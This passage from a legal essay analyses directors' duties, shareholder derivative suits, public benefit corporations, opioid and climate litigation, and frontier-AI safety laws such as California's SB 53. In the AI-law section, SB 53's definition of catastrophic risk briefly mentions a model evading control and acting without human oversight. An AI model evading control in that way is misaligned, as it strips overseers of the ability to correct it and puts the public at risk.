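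James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. In 2022 he sued Meta's directors, together with Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive and controlling shareholder and Sheryl Sandberg as a senior executive. He alleged that the defendants had harmed diversified shareholders while raising Meta's share price, so his case did not depend on a loss to Meta. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit group, supported the suit. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), the suit rested on the view that a "narrow, company-only view of shareholder primacy fails most shareholders".

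McRitchie started from the standard Delaware formula that directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. He argued that sensible stockholders diversify, so directors owe their duties to people who hold the whole market. Because a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the economy over time, he concluded that directors should manage a company in the way that is best for the economy.

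In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) described the harms McRitchie blamed on Meta. The allegations drew largely on press reports about leaked internal documents. Meta's research had linked Instagram to mental health problems in teenagers, and a change to Facebook's algorithm had raised engagement while making the site what an internal memo called "an angrier place". Meta had also allegedly spent too little on policing drug cartels and human traffickers who used its platforms. When shareholders raised these concerns in 2022, the board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion on share buybacks the year before.

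McRitchie also attributed the directors' behavior to their holdings of Meta stock. Meta requires its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of it, and Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion. People with so much money in one company gain when it beats the market, even when that hurts the rest of the market. McRitchie called this a conflict of interest, which under Delaware law would have removed the protection of the business judgment rule and made the defendants prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

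Meta's directors did not deny that they managed Meta for its own value. They said Delaware law required it, and Laster agreed. He thought the point so basic that no Delaware judge had needed to state it, remarking that "Fish don't talk about water." When the standard formula says that directors owe duties to a company and "its" shareholders, it means the shareholders of that one company, as investors in that company. The state Supreme Court's decisions assume this, so Laster, as a trial judge, could not have changed the rule.

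Laster did not want to make directors protect their investors' wider portfolios, and some of his reasons are strong. Investors hold different portfolios, so directors would not know whose to protect. He also relied on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that what is good for a portfolio may be bad for the public. An investor who owns every firm in an industry may do best when all of them produce less and charge more. Kahan and Rock also doubt that shareholder votes can settle social questions that ordinary elections have not.

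Laster accused McRitchie of caricaturing existing law, under which directors can and should consider harm to society if it affects the company's long-term value. A company that becomes a "pariah", he wrote, will not create lasting value for its shareholders. This is true of many companies, including some whose products poison their customers, but not in the situation McRitchie was complaining about, where the harm falls on other people and does not reduce the company's value. Laster seems to have recognised this, since he described the tendency of companies to push costs onto others as McRitchie's strongest argument and "a serious concern".

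A more modest argument for diversified investors is that directors may protect the market but have no duty to. Jeffrey Gordon, one of the scholars McRitchie cited, argues that large investors should use their votes to press companies to consider the whole portfolio, and that the business judgment rule would protect directors who did so. John Coffee, another law professor, makes a similar argument and adds that charter clauses waiving damages would protect them further. This would help where directors are willing, but it gives a shareholder no claim against a board that refuses.

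As an alternative, Laster noted that Delaware lets a company tailor its directors' duties in its charter, so a company whose founders agreed with McRitchie could write his rule into it. This offers little help at a company like Meta, because directors have to propose a charter amendment and shareholders have to approve it, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity.

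Even if McRitchie had won, the public would have gained only indirect protection. A teenager's depression would have counted only to the extent that it reduced economic output, and a disaster in a country with few listed companies would hardly have counted at all.

### Pension members and fossil-fuel investments

Two academics in Britain, law professor Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, tried to widen the group of people who can enforce directors' duties. Both belonged to the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), the pension fund for university staff and one of the country's largest private schemes. They objected to cuts in their pensions and to the fund's continued investment in oil, gas and coal despite its stated ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050.

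USS Ltd, the trustee company that runs the fund, has no shareholders, so nobody could use the Companies Act procedure that ClientEarth used. The two men instead relied on an older form of derivative claim developed by judges. They asked the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties by having no plan to sell the fossil-fuel investments, and that this breach had caused the company loss.

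*Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims* (McGaughey, 2025) argues that pension members pay for the whole operation and so should be able to enforce the directors' duties, as shareholders can elsewhere. McGaughey relied on a 2013 judgment in which Mr Justice Briggs spoke of letting someone with "a sufficient interest" sue for the benefit of all the company's stakeholders. He also argued that trustees must avoid a significant risk of financial harm when they invest, and that fossil fuels would become almost worthless if governments kept to the Paris Agreement.

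The High Court refused permission in 2022. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), USS replied that selling immediately was not necessarily the best way to reach net zero. It also said it had used its position as an investor to press companies such as Shell to do more. The judge was not satisfied that the company had suffered any immediate financial loss.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in July 2023. Lady Justice Asplin held that a derivative claim of this kind requires a loss to the company and a corresponding loss to the claimant. She reasoned that matching losses show that the claimant and the company share an interest. Linklaters' *UK Court of Appeal confirms derivative action relating to climate change should not proceed* describes the worry behind this requirement, that people would otherwise pursue their own grievances in the company's name. The claimants also had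 to show that the directors had been dishonest or improperly benefited at the company's expense, though the benefit did not need to be financial.

Asplin found no prima facie case of loss, so the fossil-fuel claim fell "at the first hurdle". She distinguished the pension fund from the trustee company that runs it. A failed oil investment makes the members' fund poorer without making the company poorer. She thought the academics were really attacking the trustee's investment policy and should have sued the trustee for breach of trust.

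McGaughey replies that the separation is artificial, because all of the company's money comes from the fund. He also argues that older cases allowed derivative claims where the company had lost nothing, and that the Court of Appeal did not discuss them. Asplin reasoned that pension members have different interests from one another. McGaughey answers that shareholders do too, and that nobody thinks this stops them from suing.

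These replies are stronger on who may sue than on whether there was a loss. He relied on a report from Imperial College London and the International Energy Agency that found renewable energy had outperformed fossil fuels over the previous ten years. That is some evidence of a poor investment, but the fund could have earned less than it might have even if no director breached a duty. He also cited Russian holdings worth £450 million, most of which USS sold or gave up after the invasion of Ukraine. But the war caused that loss, and investors in Russian banks lost money too.

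There is also a practical objection to letting many more people sue, which is the cost of defending the claims. USS (2023) complained that it had spent members' pension money on defending the case, and obtained a costs order against the claimants. McGaughey nevertheless wants Parliament to let pension members, trade unions and environmental groups bring derivative claims. If Parliament did this without changing the directors' duties, the new claimants would face the same difficulty that ClientEarth faced as a shareholder.

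McRitchie and McGaughey both argued that harm to the public also caused investors financial losses. McRitchie claimed the losses fell on shareholders' other investments, and McGaughey on a pension fund. Neither asked a court to treat public harm by itself as grounds for a claim.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware has allowed companies to do that since 2013, when it introduced the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

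In the imaginary example, the directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the full $100 billion of expected harm against the $20 billion gain. They could refuse to proceed because the danger to other people was too great, without arguing that refusing would be profitable in the long run. The directors of an ordinary corporation can also refuse, but they need a reason connected with the company's own value.

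The law does much less to make them refuse. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duties in balancing these interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that studied the 1% risk and went ahead would have a good chance of meeting that test, particularly if it thought the product would also do a lot of good. The protection resembles the business judgment rule, except that the directors can appeal to more interests to justify their decision.

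The section also limits what happens if directors fail to balance at all. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the clause that waives damages. So if the charter has the usual clause, a shareholder can at most win a court order. Owning stock in the company generally does not count as a conflict, which rules out the argument McRitchie made about Meta's directors.

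The people whose interests the directors must weigh cannot enforce the duty, which section 365 says is not owed to them. Only shareholders can sue, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need a stake of $10 billion. Once the company was listed, they would need only $2 million, which is within reach of many pension funds. ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell would have fallen far short of either threshold.

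The 2% rule leaves enforcement to shareholders with little reason to sue. If the imaginary company took its gamble, a 2% shareholder's part of the $15 billion expected profit would be $300 million, and an ordinary investor would probably be content with that. Some might still sue out of principle or because the gamble put their other investments at risk. In the second case, McRitchie's argument about diversified investors might be useful after all.

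There is very little case law on this. The form is young, and many of the companies that use it are small and privately held. No published Delaware decision appears to have held directors liable for striking the balance badly, or to have explained when a decision about a large but improbable harm is one that no person of sound judgment would approve. A court might decide that ignoring a danger to millions of people fails the test, or it might equally defer to any board that wrote down its reasons. The existing duties about breaking the law still apply, however, and directors of a public benefit corporation can face an oversight claim like the one against AmerisourceBergen's directors.

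Two leading AI developers are public benefit corporations. Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into one, OpenAI Group PBC, which a non-profit foundation controls. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a similar form, but gave up that status in 2024. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations.

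OpenAI also accepted a condition that goes beyond the statute. To secure the Delaware attorney general's agreement not to oppose the restructuring, it promised that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On those questions, the directors should therefore give no weight to the $20 billion in the example. Shareholders would have little financial reason to enforce this promise, so that would fall mainly to the attorney general and the foundation.

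## Court orders before the harm and payments after it

People at risk from a company's conduct would want a court to order it to stop before anyone gets hurt. ClientEarth asked for such an order, while AmerisourceBergen's shareholders asked for money after the harm. Courts are much more willing to approve a payment to a company than to tell its directors how to run it.

### The order ClientEarth wanted

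ClientEarth asked for a mandatory injunction, which is an order to do something. It would have required Shell's directors to adopt and carry out a climate strategy that met their statutory duties, and to obey the Dutch order to cut emissions immediately. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which English judges can punish with fines or prison.

Trower considered this remedy at the permission stage, because a company gains little from a lawsuit if the court is unlikely to grant what it asks for (paragraph 79). He relied on *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores*, a 1997 House of Lords decision. Argyll had closed a loss-making supermarket although its lease required it to keep trading, and the landlord wanted an order to reopen it. The Lords refused and left the landlord to claim damages. Lord Hoffmann feared that the two sides would keep returning to court over whether Argyll was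 running the shop properly. He accepted that a promise can be clear enough to support a claim for damages but too imprecise to enforce by court order.

Hoffmann also distinguished between ordering someone to achieve a result and ordering them to carry on an activity. If a judge orders a builder to finish a wall, the court can look at the wall once and decide whether the builder obeyed. Running a business has no end point, so a judge who orders someone to run one may have to supervise them indefinitely.

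This problem is especially serious with the order for a lawful climate strategy. The order would only have required the directors to obey duties they already had, without specifying what those duties involved. Whenever Shell approved an oil field or changed a target, ClientEarth could have alleged contempt, and a judge would have had to decide again whether the strategy was reasonable. Trower thought these disputes could themselves seriously damage Shell, though the claim was supposed to prevent such damage (paragraph 81).

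Trower also found the demand to comply with the Dutch order too imprecise, although that order set a figure of 45% by 2030. The Dutch judges had left the method to Shell, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2023 could have checked whether Shell was complying "immediately" with a target seven years away.

ClientEarth replied that the judge could settle the wording after a trial, once it was clear which duties the directors had breached. Trower rejected this at paragraph 82. He held that a claimant who wants to make a company do business in a way its directors would not choose must, before the case goes any further, describe the order precisely enough for a court to supervise it. He added that drafting such an order might show how far it would intrude on the board's decisions.

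This last remark is the hardest for a campaigner to answer, because an order precise enough to enforce would have the court take over decisions that belong to the directors. ClientEarth could have asked the court to forbid any new oil field or to cap Shell's annual spending on oil, and a judge could have enforced either order. But the judge would then have been choosing Shell's strategy, and ClientEarth would have had to prove that no reasonable board could choose differently.

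Orders that block a single transaction are easier to enforce, because the transaction either goes ahead or it doesn't. The Massey Energy shareholders sought such an order when they asked Strine to halt the company's sale. He refused, but if he had agreed, nobody would have had to supervise Massey's business afterwards.

### A Polish coal plant

ClientEarth had already won a case against a single decision in Poland. In September 2018 shareholders of Enea, a state-controlled electricity company, voted at a general meeting to consent to the construction of Ostrołęka C, a coal-fired power station that Enea was developing with another utility, Energa. The plant would have had a capacity of one gigawatt and cost about €1.2 billion. ClientEarth, which held shares in Enea, asked the Regional Court in Poznań to annul the resolution. It argued that the plant would lose money because carbon prices were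 rising and renewable energy was getting cheaper, and it later used similar arguments against Shell.

The court declared the resolution invalid on 1 August 2019, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in July 2020. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *ClientEarth v. Enea*, the judges decided that the general meeting had exceeded its powers. Polish company law makes the management board responsible for running a company, and the shareholders had in effect given the board a binding instruction to build. The judges did not rule on climate risk, although ClientEarth announced the result in a press release titled *Court win in world-first climate risk case puts future of Ostrołęka C* (2019).

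ClientEarth therefore won in Poznań on much the same principle that defeated it in London, which is that directors and not shareholders manage the company.

The Polish court could grant a narrow order because Polish law lets a court annul a shareholders' resolution that conflicts with the law. The judges only had to compare one document with the company code, and ClientEarth didn't have to show that any director had been careless. The annulment took effect by itself, so the court had no compliance to supervise.

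For the same reason, the ruling did little to stop the plant. The management board could still decide on its own authority to build, and ClientEarth's *Polish energy giant sues former directors and insurer over failed coal power* (2024) acknowledges that the ruling did not officially prevent this. The sponsors suspended funding only in February 2020, when the plant was about 5% built. Together they later wrote off roughly a billion zloty.

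Lenders' policies and the takeover of Energa seem to have done more than the ruling to end the project, although the Climate Litigation Database credits the ruling. S&P Global's *Polish utilities suspend funding for Ostroleka coal project* (2020) reported that the companies blamed the European Investment Bank's refusal to lend for coal, the EU's plans for climate neutrality, and a bid for Energa by the oil refiner Orlen, which opposed new coal plants. Enea gave similar reasons in its 2020 accounts for switching the project to gas. The ruling may still have made lenders more nervous, and both companies' share prices rose by several percent after it.

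In December 2023 Enea sued the former directors and supervisory board members who had voted for the plant, and their insurers, for about 656 million zloty ($160 million) over the losses. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Enea v. Former Board Members and D&O Insurers*, Poland's Supreme Audit Office had criticised the company's risk management in 2021 and recommended holding people accountable. Shareholders approved the suit with 87% of the votes.

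The suit is closer to ClientEarth's argument than the 2019 ruling was, because Enea alleges that its former directors approved the plant without due diligence despite warnings about its finances. It also avoids many obstacles that a campaigner faces. The company itself is suing, so it needs no special permission and has its own records, and the loss has already happened. Poland's minister for state assets told parliament in April 2026 that the parties had exchanged written pleadings and the court had set a date for the first hearing (Balczun, 2026). Prosecutors had been investigating the project since July 2022 and had not charged anyone.

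According to the minister, one former supervisory board member had earned about 139,000 zloty in total from the post. Enea's claim is about 4,700 times that amount. Without the insurers, Enea might recover very little even if it won its whole claim.

### How far back shareholders can go

Claims for money are subject to time limits, which are a problem for oversight claims because a board's failure to act may stay hidden for years. On 15 December 2022, Laster ruled that the AmerisourceBergen shareholders had sued in time, but a week later he dismissed their suit on another ground.

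Delaware normally gives shareholders three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties, but nobody had decided when the three years begin if the breach consists of ignoring warnings. Akin Gump's *Just Right* (2023) describes the options Laster considered:

- **A single act.** Time runs from the directors' first wrongful decision. Laster thought this would let them go on ignoring warnings without risk once three years had passed.
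- **A continuing wrong.** Time starts only when the misconduct ends. He thought this too generous, because shareholders could then sue over events so old that evidence was stale and memories had faded.
- **Separate accrual.** Each decision, including each conscious decision to do nothing, starts its own three-year period.

He chose separate accrual for claims based on ignored warnings. He also held that the limitation period stopped running when the shareholders asked for AmerisourceBergen's records on 21 May 2019, provided that they pursued the request diligently. The period therefore reaches back three years to May 2016, so the weakening of the monitoring rules in 2015 falls outside it, but later decisions to leave those rules in place fall inside it.

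This mainly limits damages. Shareholders can still use older events as evidence of what the directors knew, which was important in a case whose warnings began in 2007. Laster left open whether the more generous continuing-wrong approach should apply to Massey claims, since choosing to break the law is arguably worse than failing to respond to warnings. Morris James' *Chancery Rules That Separate Accrual Periods Apply to an Information Systems* (2023) explains that in April 2023 he used separate accrual again in a similar suit over Walmart's opioid sales, this time for a claim that directors had failed to set up a reporting system.

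Pausing the time limit for suing when the shareholders requested records helped them a great deal. AmerisourceBergen fought the request for a year and a half and handed over about 26,000 pages only in January 2021. If that time had counted against the shareholders, the company could have shortened the period their claim covered by resisting.

### The special committee and the settlement

The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in December 2023. In January 2024 the shareholders sent 62 requests for documents and 75 written questions, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Stockholder Derivative Action* (2025), whose account of the case the parties' lawyers drafted. The shareholders also subpoenaed the company's auditor and Walgreens.

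In February the board of AmerisourceBergen, by then called Cencora, set up a special litigation committee of three directors who were not defendants. Delaware law lets a company use such a committee to take back control of a claim after a court has allowed a shareholder to sue. The committee investigates and can then pursue the claim, settle it or ask the court to dismiss it. If it asks for dismissal, the judge checks whether the committee was independent and investigated properly, and may also use their own judgment about whether dismissal is right.

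The shareholders agreed to the committee's request for a 180-day pause, and extensions kept the case on hold for well over a year. In exchange, the shareholders' lawyers got far more evidence than the records request had produced. Within a month, the committee gave them over 100,000 documents and transcripts, some 14 million pages, that the company had supplied in other opioid cases. In March 2025, the committee's lawyers spent a day presenting their findings, including the results of witness interviews.

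An earlier mediation had failed in December 2022, the day before the ruling on time limits. On 24 June 2025 the parties and the insurers tried again with Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge. He ended the day by proposing a payment of $111.25 million, which everyone accepted.

Laster approved the settlement on 13 November 2025. The defendants' insurers have paid, according to *Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund and Teamsters Local 443 Health Services Insurance*, published by the shareholders' lawyers, BLB&G. The shareholders' lawyers could ask for up to a quarter of the money, which would leave the company with about $83 million. The directors denied all wrongdoing.

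The company agreed to pay up to about $6.4 billion over 18 years in the national opioid settlement. Its recovery from the insurers, before lawyers' fees, was 1.7% of that amount. The shareholders had alleged a loss of more than $7 billion.

Several things may explain the low figure. The limits on damages for older conduct reduced what the shareholders could have won. When they settled in June, the West Virginia ruling in the company's favour still stood, and an appeal court overturned it only sixteen days before Laster approved the deal. The money also came from insurance, which is capped, and ten individuals could not have paid billions of dollars themselves, whatever a trial had shown.

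The settlement terms in the notice are purely financial and don't change how the board oversees the company. The changes to opioid monitoring came from the national settlement with state and local governments, which required a series of measures that the company was still putting in place in 2025.

### Other settlements

The AmerisourceBergen payment is the smallest of six prominent settlements in which shareholders accused directors of poor oversight, though all six are large for derivative claims. The table compares each settlement with the company's largest payment to others over the same matter. The percentages are approximate and do not account for lawyers' fees.

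| Company and year made public | Subject | Paid to the company | Largest related payment by the company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2021 | 737 MAX crashes | $237.5 million | $2.5 billion (criminal settlement) | 9.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | Users' privacy | $190 million | $5 billion (federal fine) | 3.8% |
| McKesson, 2020 | Opioid distribution | $175 million | $7.9 billion (opioid settlement) | 2.2% |
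| Cardinal Health, 2022 | Opioid distribution | $124 million | $6.4 billion (opioid settlement) | 1.9% |
| Walmart, 2024 | Opioid sales by pharmacies | $123 million | $3.1 billion (opioid settlement) | 4.0% |
| AmerisourceBergen, 2025 | Opioid distribution | $111.25 million | $6.4 billion (opioid settlement) | 1.7% |

Boeing's percentage is flattering. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost it over $20 billion, and measured against that, its shareholders recovered about 1%.

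Insurers funded at least five of the six settlements, with Meta's the possible exception. Boeing's settlement had the most detailed governance terms. The company agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, keep the roles of chairman and chief executive separate, and create an ombudsperson role for employees' safety concerns. McKesson's settlement included changes to the board's oversight of compliance, and Walmart promised to keep certain governance practices.

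The Meta case came closest to a judgment. The plaintiffs sought $8 billion, mainly to repay the company for fines and legal costs over its handling of users' data. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement amount, made public months later, was about 2.4% of the claim.

The public also learned less because of the timing. At a trial, the directors would have testified under oath about what they knew, and the judge would have had to put her findings in writing. None of the six cases produced a judgment on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

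### Why insurers end up paying

Delaware law does not let a company reimburse directors for what they pay to settle a derivative claim. Otherwise, the company would be paying itself. But Section 145 of the state's corporation law lets a company buy insurance for its directors that covers losses it could not reimburse. The company pays the premiums, and the insurer pays the settlement to the company. Shareholders therefore fund part of their own recovery through the premiums, although an insurer that covers many boards spreads the cost among their companies.

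Directors' liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has finally established it. This gives both sides of an oversight claim a reason to settle. If the shareholders prove at trial that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, the directors may lose their cover and owe more than they could ever pay. The shareholders may then lose access to the only large source of money, so if their whole case rests on bad faith, they could recover less by winning at trial than by settling.

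Insurance helps the company much less with the harm itself. In December 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that Cencora's general liability insurers did not have to pay for the opioid litigation against the company, as Bloomberg Law's *Cencora Loses Insurance Coverage Dispute Over Opioid Litigation* (2024) reported.

### Do these suits change what boards do?

There is little direct evidence on whether fear of lawsuits makes boards act on dangers. Nobody can observe which boards would have ignored a danger if they had not feared a lawsuit, and when a board reforms after a disaster, regulators, prosecutors, customers and the press are usually pushing for the same changes.

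The first reason for scepticism is that directors rarely lose their own money. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of public US companies had paid from their own pockets. Outside directors don't also work for the company, and they make up most of a typical large board. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the insurance business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered, though in principle insurers could make boards more careful by charging careless ones more or insisting on better controls.

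The suit also put little immediate pressure on the AmerisourceBergen directors. The monitoring rules changed in 2015, but the payment came only in 2025. A director focused on next quarter's results is unlikely to worry much about an insured settlement ten years away.

In September 2018, ClientEarth warned the directors of Enea, a state-controlled Polish company, that approving the coal plant could breach their duties. They approved it anyway. This is a fairly clear example of a specific legal threat failing to deter directors, but it is only one case, and these directors may have worried more about the government than about a small shareholder.

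On the other side, the best evidence comes from states that made derivative claims harder to bring. At different times, more than twenty US states passed laws requiring every shareholder to make a demand on the board before suing. Ian Appel's *Governance by Litigation* compares companies that had this protection with companies that did not yet have it. Companies with the new protection adopted more provisions that shield managers from shareholders, which suggests that the possibility of a suit had been restraining them. But the study measured takeover defences and similar rules, and giving shareholders more power does not necessarily make a company's operations safer.

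Boeing is the most informative case on safety, because its board's oversight changed so much between the two lawsuits. The first suit explains only part of that change. Two crashes and a worldwide grounding had already given the board strong reason to act when it set up its safety committee in 2019, before the 2021 ruling and settlement. The reforms still did not prevent the 2024 door-plug accident.

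Suits like these probably do more to change what boards ask for and write down than how much danger they accept. Delaware's oversight cases favor boards that have a committee, regular reports and a plan, so well-advised boards will have them. This will prevent some accidents, because a director will read a report and ask a question. The payments are too small, too late and too well insured to add much. Directors may still fear years of litigation, the release of their internal emails and testifying in court, none of which an insurer can take on, though the six settlements spared nearly all of these directors from testifying in court.

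## Safety laws and published safety frameworks for AI developers

To sue an AI developer's directors as AmerisourceBergen's shareholders did, a shareholder would need a law that the directors had knowingly let the company break. Drug wholesalers have been subject to such a law for decades, but in the United States, AI developers have been subject to one aimed at catastrophic risk only since 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

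The AI laws, like the federal drug law, require companies to have a system and to report. The drug law also bans companies from shipping a suspicious order before checking it, and the AI laws contain almost nothing comparable.

### Who is covered and what they must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies,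 how it uses outside testers, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

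The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

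New York and Illinois have copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and makes large developers register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same deadline and its own register. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

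The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the provider can contest the presumption. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

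| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report risks and incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
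| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |

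Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers.

### Does any of these laws forbid a dangerous model?

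None of the three state laws prohibits training or releasing a model on the ground that it is too dangerous. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a current registration, but developers can register by filing a form and paying their share of the costs. A company could find that its model posed a serious risk of mass death, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway. The release alone would not break any of these laws unless the company's own framework ruled it out.

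New York's legislature did pass such a ban. Under the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, and the penalties were $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

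*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments repealed the original text before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* accurately describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

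The ban would have given shareholders a much better claim, because a board that read an alarming risk assessment and approved the release could have been knowingly breaking the law. It would also have been hard to apply, because it required deciding how much risk of mass death is unreasonable for a model that might also bring large benefits, and judges dislike that kind of question. Directors could have argued, as AmerisourceBergen's directors did about suspicious orders, that nobody knew what the standard meant.

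Advocates of the ban thought it was worth the difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) described the original version of New York's bill as a way to get recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. California's legislature had a narrower aim for SB 53. Its findings describe that aim as transparency, and add that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

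The EU AI Act comes closer to limiting the danger itself. Article 55 requires a company to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them, so directors who knew of a serious risk and had the company do nothing about it could put it in breach. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses can be fined. But the Act does not ban any model in advance merely because of how dangerous it is, so the Commission has to act first.

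Companies can show they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the clearest commitment to stop in any of these regimes. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta declined to sign.

### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

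Under Trower's reasoning about Shell's net-zero target, company law alone would let directors depart from a safety framework as freely as from a climate target. In both cases the company chooses what to promise, and experts disagree about the technical judgments needed to keep the promise.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. The New York and Illinois laws impose the same duty. A large developer that breaks its own published rule therefore also breaks the law, even though no legislature wrote the rule.

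Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that could help design a biological weapon until its safeguards have passed an outside test. The safeguards fail twice. The managers tell the board, which approves the release because a competitor is about to launch. SB 53 turns what would otherwise be a business decision, perhaps a reckless one, into a violation of a statute. Directors who knew about the rule and the failed tests have knowingly let the company break the law, so they lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

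When the framework promises only to "take test results into account" before release, the company has probably complied if its board reads the results, discusses them for an hour and approves the release.

The small penalty matters less here than it seems to, because the Massey ruling bars Delaware directors from treating $1 million as the price of releasing a model a month early, even if that would be profitable. The penalty's size does affect how much shareholders could recover, since on its own it is a trivial loss to the company.

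Shareholders can use violations of these statutes as evidence in a derivative claim for disloyalty, even though only the attorney general can enforce the statutes and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. Private parties cannot sue under the Controlled Substances Act either, but AmerisourceBergen's shareholders could still bring a derivative claim. California and New York also provide that their laws do not limit rights under existing law.

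### What the directors would know

A shareholder would still have to show that the directors knew. AmerisourceBergen's directors heard about opioid controls only a few times in seven years. California's SB 53 makes it harder for directors to remain that uninformed. A large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director accused in a report. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly presents this requirement as an Illinois improvement on California's law.

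Illinois law will also require audits from 2028. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the company's safety framework, and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the auditor finds that the company ignored its own release rule and the board then does nothing, a shareholder could quote the published audit without requesting company records.

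A post from Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* connects SB 53 to oversight claims. It discusses AI systems that can modify how they improve themselves, and advises company lawyers to present the safety of these systems to the board as a matter of legal compliance, because a record that treats it as an efficiency project would look more like the SolarWinds case. According to the post, a failure to report to the state is one fact among others and does not prove bad faith. The post sees a bad-faith problem if the board was advised about SB 53 and ignored the advice, and a governance problem if nobody told the board about the law.

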